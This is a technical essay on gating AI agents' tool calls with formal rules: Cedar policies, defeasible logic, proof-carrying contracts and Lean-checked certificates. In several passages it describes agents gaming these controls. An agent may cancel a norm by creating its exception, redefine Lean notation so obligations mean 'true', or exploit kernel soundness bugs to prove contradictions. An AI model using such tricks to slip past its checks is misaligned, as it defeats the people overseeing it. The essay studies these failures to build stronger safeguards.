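The tool definitions supply part of the vocabulary, because they list the name and type of every input. A program can build a schema from them, which lets a validator reject a rule that mentions a field that doesn't exist. The validator won't detect a rule that uses the order date where the handbook refers to the delivery date, since both are dates.

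### A final-sale exception

In Cedar, a permission becomes a `permit` policy and a prohibition becomes a `forbid` policy. A requirement may be a condition on an action or a separate duty. "The agent must authenticate the customer before a refund" is a condition on an action, so it goes in the conditions of the `permit`. "The shop must pay approved refunds within 14 days" is a separate duty, which the gate can't enforce because an agent that does nothing makes no call for the gate to refuse.

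The verifier should refuse any action that no rule permits. If the rule writer forgets a permission, a customer complains and the shop finds out. If the verifier instead allows any action that no rule prohibits, and the rule writer forgets a prohibition, the shop loses money and may never notice.

Now suppose the handbook adds that final-sale items are not refundable unless they arrive faulty. In Cedar, this takes one more policy:

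```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { resource.finalSale }
unless { resource.faulty };
```

A `forbid` overrides any `permit`, so the original five conditions stay as they are. The verdicts on a further refund of 40 on order 17 change as follows:

| Order 17 | Five conditions only | With the final-sale ban | With the ban and the fault exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary item, day 18 | Permit | Permit | Permit |
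| Final sale, day 18 | Permit | Refuse | Refuse |
| Final sale, faulty, day 18 | Permit | Refuse | Permit |
| Final sale, faulty, day 45 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

In the last row, the fault lifts the ban but doesn't grant a refund, and the 30-day limit still applies. A rule writer who reads the exception as "faulty final-sale items are refundable" might mistakenly add a separate `permit` for them. One applicable `permit` is enough in Cedar, so the agent could then refund any amount on a faulty final-sale order, on any day.

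Missing data can also disable a ban. Cedar skips any policy whose evaluation ends in an error, so if order 17's record has no `finalSale` field, the `forbid` has no effect and the refund goes through. Cedar's validator catches the problem if the schema marks the field as optional. A safer rule forbids the refund unless `finalSale` is present and set to false.

### Testing the rules

Rules that look correct individually can produce errors when combined. The solver that compares two versions of a Cedar policy can also check for these errors. Let P(q) mean that the rules permit request q.

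To find unintended grants, the rule writer states a limit L(q) that no exception should break, then uses a solver to search for a q where P(q) is true and L(q) is false. If the limit is "no refunds after day 30", the solver would return a faulty final-sale order on day 45, revealing the extra `permit`.

A vacuous rule never affects a verdict, either because its conditions can't all be met at once or because other rules already cover every case it applies to. A careless edit might, for example, leave a rule for deliveries "more than 30 and less than 14 days ago". To test whether a rule is vacuous, the rule writer deletes it and uses the solver to search for a request whose verdict changes.

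Contradictions are less obvious in Cedar than in ordinary logic. If the handbook also lets loyalty members return anything within 60 days, that promise conflicts with the final-sale ban. The gate will still return a decision, because `forbid` always overrides `permit`, but the shop may have intended the promise to override the ban. The solver can produce an order to which both clauses apply, and a manager then has to decide which should take precedence.

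Gaps are the hardest faults to find because nothing in the rules shows what their author forgot. If the courier loses a parcel, for example, there is no delivery date, so the 30-day condition can't be met and the agent can't issue a refund. No solver will flag this unless someone has stated that lost parcels should be refunded. The shop needs test cases with agreed answers, preferably from staff who handle returns and did not write the rules.

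Some of these checks are now available commercially. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes a service in preview that denies an agent all tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts policies from material the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the customer can see which recorded calls it would block.

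Replaying recorded calls is a good way to find gaps, because a sudden block on routine work is easy to spot. Drafting rules from logs is riskier, because a log records what the agent did whether or not the company wanted it, so the rules can end up permitting unwanted habits. None of the checks in Help Net Security's account compares the meaning of a drafted rule with the sentence it came from, which leaves that comparison to the people who approve the draft.

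### Duties that apply after a violation

Handbooks also contain duties, including duties that apply after something has gone wrong. The best-known system of deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, handles such duties badly.

Standard deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic, where Oφ means that φ is obligatory. O¬φ means that φ is forbidden, and ¬O¬φ means that φ is permitted. Oφ is true if φ holds in every ideal world, meaning every world in which all obligations are met. The logic assumes that at least one ideal world exists, so obligations can't conflict, and Oφ implies ¬O¬φ. The definition of Oφ also means that if φ logically implies ψ, then Oφ implies Oψ.

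Suppose the handbook forbids refunds on a final-sale item, but if the shop does refund it, the refund must be in store credit. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when someone violates another obligation. A colleague has promised a customer the refund, and the shop will honour the promise. Let *r* be "the shop refunds the item" and *c* be "the shop refunds the item in store credit".

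1. O¬*r* (the ban)
2. *r* → O*c* (the contrary-to-duty obligation)
3. *r* (the refund is happening)
4. O*c* (from 2 and 3)
5. O*r* (from 4, because a refund in store credit is a refund)
6. ¬O¬*r* (from 5, because obligations can't conflict)

Line 6 contradicts line 1, although the handbook itself is fine. In classical logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including "the agent may refund 10,000 on order 17". A gate that uses a verifier for this logic would accept that proof, because every step in it is valid.

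Rewriting line 2 as O(*r* → *c*) removes the contradiction, but it also removes the duty, because O*c* no longer follows once the refund happens. ¬*r* implies every conditional that starts with *r*, so the ban alone already yields O(*r* → *c*), and equally O(*r* → "the shop pays twice"). The logic defines obligations by ideal worlds, which contain no violations, so it can't specify what the shop should do after one.

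*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a well-known case of the same form. A cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The paper also covers other kinds of problem, including Ross's paradox and Plato's dilemma. In Ross's paradox, the duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, which the agent could apparently fulfil by burning it. In Plato's dilemma, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner and then has to take their child to hospital. The sensible answer is to break the promise, but standard deontic logic treats the two duties as a contradiction.

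### Rules that can be overridden

Defeasible deontic logic allows some rules to have exceptions. A strict rule has none, while a defeasible rule gives its conclusion unless something stronger opposes it. A defeater can block a conclusion but never establish one. A priority relation, written >, determines which of two opposing rules wins. In the traffic example, the permission to turn right is a defeater that blocks the prohibition on proceeding when the turn is safe, without obliging anyone to turn.

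The final-sale policy could look like this:

```
r1: five conditions                      ⇒ refund allowed
r2: final sale                           ⇒ refund not allowed
r3: final sale, faulty, five conditions  ⇒ refund allowed
r2 > r1    r3 > r2
```

A proof needs a rule that supports the conclusion and whose conditions hold. It must also show that every rule for the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger rule that does. For a faulty final-sale item on day 18, r3 applies and overrides r2, so the shop can pay. On day 45, neither r1 nor r3 applies, so no applicable rule opposes r2.

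The store-credit duty also causes no problem in defeasible deontic logic, where an obligation follows only if some rule provides it. A duty to pay in credit therefore doesn't imply a duty to pay. The shop has broken one rule and must now follow another, which is the intended reading of the handbook. However, the rule writer must spell out every link between obligations that the shop does want.

Neufeld notes that computing the conclusions takes only linear time. The difficulties lie in handling missing facts and setting priorities. As with negation in Datalog, a derivation has to cover what is absent as well as what is present. If nobody recorded that the item was a final sale, r2 doesn't apply and r1's conclusion stands. The priorities are also policy decisions, since replacing r2 > r1 with r1 > r2 removes the final-sale ban without changing the text of any rule.

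For a policy this small, the Cedar version with `unless` is easier to read and does the same job. Defeasible logic becomes worthwhile when a handbook has exceptions several layers deep, written by different people at different times.

Hatschka and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a solver generates every outcome consistent with the rules and then picks the best. Each obligation has a level and a weight. The solver first minimises the weight of unmet obligations at the highest level, then moves down. In Plato's dilemma, helping the child is at level 3 and going to the dinner is at level 2, so the solver chooses the hospital. If several small obligations together should equal one large one, they can all share a level, with the small weights adding up to the large one. Whoever writes the rules must rank all obligations on one scale, and Hatschka and colleagues warn that intricate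 policies lead to large programs.

Strict ranking has a further problem when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, point out that if everything an agent does carries some risk of breaking its top rule, it may ignore its other rules and its task to reduce that risk slightly. For example, a shop agent that ranked customer privacy strictly above everything else might never open an order. Neufeld et al. let a large gain on a lower rule outweigh a tiny loss on a higher one, but they enforce the rules through penalties during training, which don't guarantee that any particular action will follow the rules.

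### Vegan Pac-Man

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested defeasible rules on a program that had learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man by trial and error (*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). Pac-Man moves through a maze eating pellets while two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander about. Touching a ghost normally loses the game. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while and he can eat them for 200 points each, which the "vegan" rule forbids.

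Before each move, a component called the normative supervisor turns the current positions into facts and passes them, with the rules, to SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible logic. If a scared ghost is within one cell of the square to the north, moving north might mean eating it, so the prover concludes that Pac-Man must not go north. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the learned program picks the one it rates highest from the rest. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the least bad move by scoring each one as the number of norms it follows minus the number it breaks, which treats all norms as equally important.

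The researchers ran 100 games for each set of rules. These are the results for the version of the program that had learned to hunt scared ghosts:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1211.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
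| Eat no blue ghosts and avoid danger spots | 87% | 1336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The supervisor works, but it fails in some positions. Pac-Man can end up between two scared ghosts, or in a corner with one coming at him, where every move may mean eating a ghost. He can also eat a power pellet and a ghost in the same move, and no rule applies because the ghost wasn't scared when the supervisor checked.

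The violation reports showed that these failures could happen at four places in the maze, so the researchers added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from them when a ghost was near. They report that this eliminated the violations. But 0.01 blue ghosts per game over 100 games is one ghost, so the drop to zero could easily be luck.

The vegan rule's perfect record did not hold in a longer test by Hatschka and colleagues. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts under the SPINdle supervisor and about 31 under their own answer-set version, which took 6.7 seconds on average instead of 10.1. When the rule forbade eating only blue ghosts, their Pac-Man ate about one ghost in 1,000 games but won slightly less often than the original. They suggest this was probably because avoiding eating a ghost took priority over winning.

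A gate that judges one move at a time can let an agent reach a position where every option breaks a rule. For example, a shop's agent could promise a refund by email, which no rule forbids, before checking whether the item was a final sale. If it was, issuing the refund would break a rule. Unlike Pac-Man, the agent can usually do nothing, but then it breaks its promise.

In Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, advisers representing different stakeholders present arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and a learning agent trains under their supervision. Because writing out all the exceptions by hand is laborious, he also offers an algorithm that extracts the arguments automatically. He calls an agent's gaming of its norms "norm avoidance", and his experiments include cases where the agent itself brings about the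 condition that cancels a norm. Every exception creates an incentive to do this. For example, if the support agent can tick the "faulty" box on an order, it can cancel the final-sale ban whenever a customer is persistent enough.

### Translating policies with language models

Writing rules by hand is slow, and several companies now have a language model write the first draft. Researchers call the translation of ordinary language into a formal language autoformalisation.

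*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), from the company Sondera, describes a pipeline that produces Cedar policies. A program derives the schema from the tool definitions, and Gemini 3 Pro drafts rules from the agent's instructions, the tools and the policy document. Cedar's tools then check the draft for syntax errors, unknown fields, vacuous rules and conflicts, and send any errors back for up to three more attempts. A smaller model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the text.

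Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on the clinical policy from Hong and colleagues' study, which has 88 rules for an agent that reads and writes medical records. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 of the rules, and an automated hazard analysis produced the other 38. Mondl and colleagues state that the earlier study hand-coded 23 of the 88 and that their pipeline covers more, though Hong and colleagues themselves count 34 as enforceable. Mondl and colleagues also had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, transcribe extra constraints from the earlier study's code, so some of the Cedar rules in the test did not come from the policy text.

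Coverage measures only whether a clause has a rule, and some of the published rules differ from their clauses. Under the policy, the agent should confirm whether an apparent duplicate entry is intended, but the Cedar rule forbids duplicates outright because the recorded test runs contained no signal for such a confirmation. Two other rules require the user to confirm before the agent writes to a record. One blocks the write if the session data shows that confirmation is missing, and the other blocks it unless the data shows that confirmation took place. If the session data is absent, only the second rule blocks the write. The base policy also permits any action that no rule forbids, so if the pipeline misses a clause, the agent can take any action that only that clause restricts.

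To test the rules, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs and counted how many the rules would have blocked. Sondera (2026) announced that the rules "blocked every adversarial unsafe write attempt (99 of 99)". In the paper, 99 is the number of runs with manipulative prompts in which the agent tried to write anything, and nobody had separately established which of those writes were unsafe. The rules also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary-task runs in which the agent tried to write. A single line of Cedar forbidding all writes would have blocked every run in both groups.

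The confirmation requirement is the most likely explanation. Each of its two rules fired 416 times, more than any other, so the recorded agents apparently seldom asked for confirmation in the required form. Agents that knew about the requirement might get much more work approved. The researchers say they measured enforcement, not usefulness, and warn that developers will switch off policies that are too strict. These numbers can't show whether the rules block bad writes and allow good ones.

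Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare a model's written answers with a formal policy. Amazon's best-known figure for them is "up to 99% verification accuracy", which AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* reports for unambiguous translations from natural language to formal logic. This is a best case, and it excludes ambiguous language, which is the hardest to translate. The figure measures how well the checks judge answers, not what share of the rules drawn from a handbook will be right. Even if each rule had a 99% chance of being right and errors were independent, an 88-rule policy would have only a 41% chance of containing no mistakes (0.99⁸⁸ ≈ 0.41).

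The checks also have to translate each answer into logic before evaluating it. A gate on tool calls avoids that step because a call already arrives as named fields with definite values. The remaining risk is in the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) states that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. The new workflows revise the rules, or the descriptions of ambiguous variables, until a failing policy passes the customer's tests. This helps if the tests are right, but a policy that misreads the handbook can still pass if the tests contain the same misreading.

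A more useful feature, I would guess for most shops, is a plain one described in

AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes how each generated rule and variable links to the original text, so a reviewer can read them side by side. An organization can also have two models translate the same handbook separately, then use a solver to find requests on which the two versions give different results. Each difference reveals either a mistake or an ambiguous sentence, but this method misses any misreading that both models share.

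### Words that no rule settles

Suppose the handbook lets the agent extend the 30 days if the customer has a "reasonable excuse". The rule writer could list hospital stays, floods and bereavements, but the list would omit some reasonable excuses and allow some unreasonable ones, such as a hospital stay that ended on day 2. No wording can settle every case in advance, a feature of language that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers a child's electric toy car.

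One response is to replace the vague clause with a precise one that roughly matches it. Hong and colleagues take the instruction not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can check this, but the tools stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back". Mondl and colleagues' rules turn "retrieve only what's needed" into a ban on requests for more than 50 records. Legitimate requests in their data are typically for 10 or fewer, so an agent could fetch 40 records it doesn't need and stay within the rule. Substitutes like these are often useful, as long as the business using them remembers that a permitted request may still break the original clause.

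The shop can instead delegate the judgement to a manager on duty. The rule then requires the manager's signed statement that the excuse is acceptable, and the gate checks the signature, the manager's authority and the order number. The resulting derivation proves that an authorised person accepted the excuse, but no derivation could prove that the excuse was reasonable.

A language model can fill the same role more cheaply, but its verdicts may vary and a customer may persuade it to change them. The shop should therefore let the model narrow what the fixed rules allow, but never widen it. If the rules cap every refund at the price and every extension at 60 days, a customer who fools the model can get only a refund within those limits.

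The gate can also escalate, holding the action until a person decides. Sondera lists this as a verdict alongside allowing and denying. Escalation suits rare or expensive cases. If a shop escalates 5% of its 1,000 daily refund requests and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews take two and a half hours a day. At 50%, the shop needs several full-time staff, and tired people start approving everything. Recording the reasons for decisions helps reduce escalations. If managers always accept a hospital stay that covers day 30, the shop can make that a rule and stop asking them.

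## Producing and checking a derivation

The shop's Datalog refund rule left the deadline and the price limit to another program. Two more rules with arithmetic tests complete it:

```
R1: in_time(O)         ← days_since_delivery(O, D), D ≤ 30
R2: within_price(O, A) ← price(O, P), refunded(O, R), R + A ≤ P
R3: may_refund(O, A)   ← owns(C, O), authenticated(C), confirmed(C, O, A),
                         in_time(O), within_price(O, A)
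```

All three are Horn rules, which can have any number of conditions but only one conclusion. O is an order, A an amount, C a customer, D the days since delivery, P a price and R the total already refunded. The comparisons at the ends of R1 and R2 are side conditions, which the checker calculates instead of looking them up.

Suppose order 17 belongs to a customer called Ines, who wants 40 back. The shop's systems supply six facts:

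```
F1: owns(ines, 17)             F4: days_since_delivery(17, 18)
F2: authenticated(ines)        F5: price(17, 80)
F3: confirmed(ines, 17, 40)    F6: refunded(17, 30)
```

The full derivation takes three lines:

| Line | Rule | Substitution | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | O = 17, D = 18 | F4 | in_time(17) |
| 2 | R2 | O = 17, A = 40, P = 80, R = 30 | F5, F6 | within_price(17, 40) |
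| 3 | R3 | C = ines, O = 17, A = 40 | F1, F2, F3, line 1, line 2 | may_refund(17, 40) |

Each line names a rule and gives a substitution, a value for every variable in that rule. The premises are the facts or earlier lines that meet the rule's conditions, and the conclusion is what the rule yields. Line 1 also requires 18 to be at most 30, and line 2 requires 30 + 40 = 70 to be at most 80. Both are true, so line 3 permits the refund.

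A language model can write this trace, but an ordinary program can do it more reliably. The program starts with the goal `may_refund(17, 40)`, finds that only R3 has a conclusion of that form, and turns R3's conditions into smaller goals. It continues until only facts and sums remain. If several rules could reach the same goal, it tries one, and if that fails, goes back and tries another. A Datalog engine, which works forwards from the facts, can produce the same trace by recording the rule and premises it uses each time it derives a new fact.

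### The checking algorithm

The checker goes through the trace once:

1. **Parse.** It reads the call and the trace according to a fixed grammar and refuses anything malformed or too long. It also requires the amount to be positive, because a refund of −500 would pass the test in R2.
2. **Match each line to a rule.** It finds the named rule in the rule base and fills in the variables from the substitution. The result must be exactly the premises and conclusion on that line.
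3. **Look up the premises.** A cited fact must be in the gate's own store of accepted facts, and a cited line must come earlier in the trace.
4. **Evaluate the side conditions.** It does the sums and comparisons.
5. **Compare the last conclusion with the requested action.** It works out the required conclusion from the call. A call to refund 40 on order 17 requires `may_refund(17, 40)`.

If any step fails, the gate refuses the call.

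Step 3 allows only earlier lines to be cited, to prevent circular reasoning. Under the shop's delegation rule, a person is authorised if someone authorised delegates to them. Without this restriction, two clerks who had delegated to each other could each cite the other's authority, even though nobody else had authorised either of them.

If the facts are true and the rules are right, every line that passes these steps is true. The first line can rest only on facts and arithmetic, and each later line can rest only on those and on lines the checker has already accepted. This holds regardless of who wrote the trace or why.

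If Ines confirms 60 instead, line 2 needs 30 + 60 = 90 to be at most 80, so step 4 fails. An agent that still tried to pay her 60 could set R to 0, but line 2 would then cite `refunded(17, 0)`, which is not in the store. It could keep line 2 from the trace for 40 and write 60 in line 3, but R3 would then require `within_price(17, 60)`, which no line establishes. It could also submit the valid trace for 40 with a call for 60, but step 5 would catch the mismatch. If the checker returns the line and the failed test, here "line 2: 90 ≤ 80 is false", an honest agent can work out that 50 would pass.

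With a fixed rule base, checking each line takes one rule lookup and a limited number of premise lookups and sums. Checking time is therefore proportional to the length of the trace, as long as lookups take about the same time regardless of the number of facts. The trace for 40 needs six fact lookups, two references to earlier lines and two arithmetic tests. A computer does this in microseconds once the facts are in memory, so fetching them from the courier and the payment system will probably take most of the time.

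### Premises about what is absent

Suppose the shop adds "not `hold(C)`" to R3, so that customers with a fraud hold can't get refunds. No trace in this format can show that Ines has no hold, because a Horn derivation stays valid when someone adds facts. Every fact it cites is still there. If the fraud team places a hold on Ines tomorrow, a trace that is valid today will still be valid.

The simplest remedy is for the checker to search for a hold itself. The trace marks the premise as negative, and the checker confirms that the list of holds has no entry for Ines. This works if the list is complete and holds are recorded facts. If other rules determine who has a hold, the checker has to run those too.

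The checker must also distinguish a query that finds no record from one that gets no answer. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a timeout does not prove that no matching record exists. If a programmer carelessly treated an empty response as an empty list, every customer would pass the fraud check whenever the fraud database was down.

Another remedy is to replace the negative premise with a positive one. The fraud team's system issues a signed statement that Ines is clear until 15:00, and R3 requires that statement. If the statement is missing, the gate blocks the action. But a hold placed at 14:10 has no effect until 15:00, so the shop has to either use short-lived clearances or accept some risk.

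If another company owns the list and won't share all of it, that company can sort the entries alphabetically and sign each neighbouring pair. A signed statement that "ingrid" comes directly after "ilan" proves that "ines", which would fall between them, is not on the list. DNSSEC, the security extension to the internet's domain name system, uses the same method to prove that a domain name doesn't exist.

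### Proof-carrying contracts

The refund rules specify which calls may run, whereas in Ciliberto and colleagues' proof-carrying contracts, the parties specify conditions that must stay true, and the agent has to prove that each call preserves them. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the money and documents covered by the contract, checks the proofs and runs the tools.

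Their main example is the family trip with the 2,000-euro budget, for which the family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. Three clauses must hold at every instant, including while a call is running:

- The agent has committed at most 2,000 euros to travel, including fees.
- The passport has gone to nobody except the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

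The Airlock also holds 300 euros in escrow for the agency's fee. The agency gets the money once its agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the money goes back to the family.

No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so both sides agree in advance on an "expert", a model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. Under the contract, the expert's recorded rating counts as true.

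#### The obligation for one call

Each tool comes with a transition model D(i, s, s′), which means that the system might pass through state s′ if the tool runs with input i from state s. The model must include every state that occurs, including those produced by failures, partial results and changes that other people make during the call. It may also include states that never occur, which only makes the proof harder.

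The agent sees only part of the state, its view v. With C for the clauses, the obligation for a call is:

for every state s with View(s) = v and C(s):

(∃s′ D(i, s, s′)) and (∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)))

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros to the first night and wants to book the second for 500 at a hotel rated 8. Under the model, the total committed afterwards is 900 if the booking fails and 1,400 if it succeeds. Both totals are within the 2,000 limit, the hotel's rating is high enough, and the booking doesn't affect the passport, so the call passes. A third night at 700 could bring the total to 2,100, so there would be no proof that the booking stays within the limit.

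The ∃ part requires the model to include at least one possible outcome for the call. Otherwise, if the model didn't cover negative prices, a booking for −500 euros would have no possible outcomes, and "every outcome satisfies the clauses" would be true because there were none.

Because the agent can't see everything, its proof must hold for every state consistent with its view. If the view showed only that the total committed was between 1,400 and 1,500 euros, the agent would have to assume 1,500 and could spend at most 500 more. Hiding the exact total protects the family's privacy, but it also means that some safe bookings are refused.

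The Airlock writes the obligation from the contract and the tool models, and the agent supplies only the proof, in Lean. The agent must also be unable to change the notation used in the obligation. Lean lets authors define new notation, so an agent could redefine the obligation's symbols so that it just means "true". Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already exploited notation in this way in a system for submitting Lean proofs. The Airlock can avoid the problem by building the obligation directly in the kernel's language, which user-defined notation doesn't affect.

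#### A session under the travel contract

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with a session in which the agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere because it pays the agency a commission. The expert hasn't rated the hotel, so the Airlock refuses. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5. It asks again and gets the same rating, because the Airlock reuses the recorded verdict. It then finds the Hotel Aurora, which the expert rates 8, and books the first night for 900 euros.

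Next, an email claiming to come from the visa office asks for the passport to be sent to an unknown address. The agent tries to send it there but can't prove that the recipient is approved, so it sends the passport to the consulate instead. The Airlock refuses the agent's first claim for the 300 euros because the visa hasn't come through yet, then pays a second claim after it has, without asking the family.

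The session is an illustration, not an experiment. Its proofs involve short lists and simple sums, which Lean's automation can handle, and a policy engine could decide the same calls. The session doesn't show an agent dealing with clauses that no fixed procedure can decide.

#### Time passing between calls

Conditions can change while the agent is looking for a proof. Between calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control routine that waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. Each request specifies the maximum number of runs its proof covers. The proof must show that the call is still safe after any number of runs up to that maximum, and it expires if the routine runs more times than that. Each proof authorises only one call.

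A second example from Ciliberto and colleagues shows why waiting can be dangerous. An agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget B. The bill so far is b, it grows by at most r per minute, and stopping all the jobs takes up to h minutes. Requiring b ≤ B is not enough, because the bill keeps growing during the shutdown. The clause instead reserves enough money to stop:

b + rh ≤ B

With a budget of 1,000, a bill of 900, a rate of 10 per minute and a shutdown time of 5 minutes, the left side is 950, so the contract holds. If the agent asks to add jobs that raise the rate to 25, the left side becomes 1,025 and the Airlock refuses, although 100 of the budget is unspent. The control routine can wait for *p* minutes if b + r(p + h) ≤ B, which allows at most 5 minutes at the original rate. Once shutdown starts, the clause stays true because after *u* minutes the bill has risen by at most *ru*, while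 the maximum cost of the remaining shutdown has fallen by *ru*.

#### The two guarantees

In their commitment theorem, Ciliberto and colleagues prove by induction that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. If the clauses hold before an operation, they hold throughout it. For a tool call, this follows from the accepted proof, and for the control routine, from a proof that the Airlock checks once, at the start.

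The completion theorem guarantees that the contract ends in at most one of three ways. It is void if its starting conditions were not met, and settled if the agreed payment procedure ran from a state in which the goal held. It is terminated if the control routine detected a reason to stop, such as a refused visa. If there is a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bank will complete the transfer or that the agent will ever arrange the trip.

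Both theorems depend on assumptions, which Ciliberto and colleagues list openly:

| Assumption | What must be true | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only proofs of true statements | A bug in Lean's kernel |
| Coverage | The tool models include every state that can occur during a call | A hotel adds a fee that the model rules out |
| Initialisation and control | The contract starts within its clauses, and the control routine keeps it there | The routine starts to close the contract after the deadline |
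| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Someone changes the amount after the check |
| Fidelity | The records describe the world correctly | The records show a room that the hotel has given away |
| Adequacy | Keeping the clauses gives the protection the parties want | The contract doesn't require the flight and hotel dates to match |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own copy of the payment password |

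The commitment theorem needs only the first four, but it covers only the Airlock's records. Extending it to real money and passports also requires fidelity and adequacy, which depend on hotels and banks as well as mathematics. Isolation makes the guarantees the same for every agent, so the parties don't have to examine the one they hire.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published the formal definitions and machine-checked proofs in Lean 4. The proofs are good evidence that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but they can't show that a particular booking service meets those assumptions.

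Ciliberto and colleagues also describe risks that remain when the mechanism works. A hotel could write its description to please the expert. The agent may not find a proof before its request expires. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company sees whatever the agent sends it, even if every tool call has a proof. Two parties could use an enforceable contract to collude against someone else, or to make a threat more credible. They leave it to later work to measure how often agents find the proofs in time and at what cost. They say that such a test should count completed tasks as well as violations, since a gate that refused everything would allow no violations.

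### Action certificates

Koomullil, whose Lean certificates must pass an audit of their axioms, applies an older method, Hoare logic, to agent actions. In Hoare logic, {P} action {Q} means that if P is true before the action, Q is true after it. For deleting a file, P might be that the file is in the agent's own folder and has a backup, and Q that the file is gone and every other file is unchanged. If each action's Q implies the next action's P, the separate proofs combine into one certificate for the whole sequence. Koomullil's compiled version of this certificate uses no axioms.

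This design requires someone to write the preconditions for each type of action. In a proof-carrying contract, the Airlock instead computes the condition for each call from the contract's clauses and the tool model. The contract's author can still forget a clause, but doesn't have to think of every way an action could break one.

Forgotten conditions were a problem in Koomullil's own test, in which he injected unsafe actions into a controlled file system. The Lean-checked version blocked 67% of them, short of his 95% target. A deny-list, which blocks commands that match forbidden text patterns, blocked 28%, and an unprotected system blocked none. The Lean version did not block any of the harmless deletions and other destructive actions that it should have allowed.

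A third of the unsafe actions went through. Koomullil says the log of missed attacks shows exactly which conditions to extend. On this account, Lean checked the conditions correctly, but they were incomplete. Adding the missing ones should stop those attacks, but only testing with new attacks could show how many others are missing.

### Bugs in the checker

The refund checker can be a few hundred lines of code, which a careful programmer can read in an afternoon. Lean is far larger, although its kernel is small. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, defines a soundness bug as one that lets the kernel accept a false statement. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one such bug can make every obligation in the travel contract provable, including the one for sending the passport to a stranger.

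#### Soundness bugs in 2026

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious metaprogram, which is code that runs in the same process as the kernel while Lean processes a proof file. Such code can make Lean accept bad proofs in cruder ways even without the bug. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

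A worse bug followed six days later. Ramana Kumar had produced a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The bug worked even against comparator, as Lean (2026) acknowledged when releasing the fix. For certain new data types, the kernel builds a simplified helper type. This helper type left out any parameters that the data never used, so the kernel never checked them, and a badly formed parameter could lead to a proof of a contradiction. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes this as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Lean's normal front end would have caught the bad parameter, but an attacker could send the definition straight to the kernel.

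Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar exploited both in a single proof. Nanoda's bug had recently been made public and fixed, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues observe that if a gate requires several checkers to accept a proof, only one of them has to be sound. This makes an attack much harder, because the attacker needs an unfixed bug in every checker. However, Kumar showed that a determined person can still succeed against two checkers.

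AI systems are also getting good at finding soundness bugs in proof checkers. Lean (2026) lists three soundness issues, found through adversarial testing with AI, among the fixes in September's version 4.34.0. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) adds that OpenAI reported them and that an OpenAI agent turned one into two proofs of a contradiction. Mathematicians seldom try to deceive their proof checker, but an agent may do so to get its call to run, and it may be as capable as the systems that found these bugs.

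Like Lean, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz episode.

#### Proofs that bypass the kernel

A false proof can appear to succeed without the kernel checking it. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the `apply?` command could report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem, and Lean didn't show its usual warning about an unfinished proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of errors in tests of AI theorem provers, describes this bug and recommends using fixed versions of Lean and inspecting the axioms behind each result.

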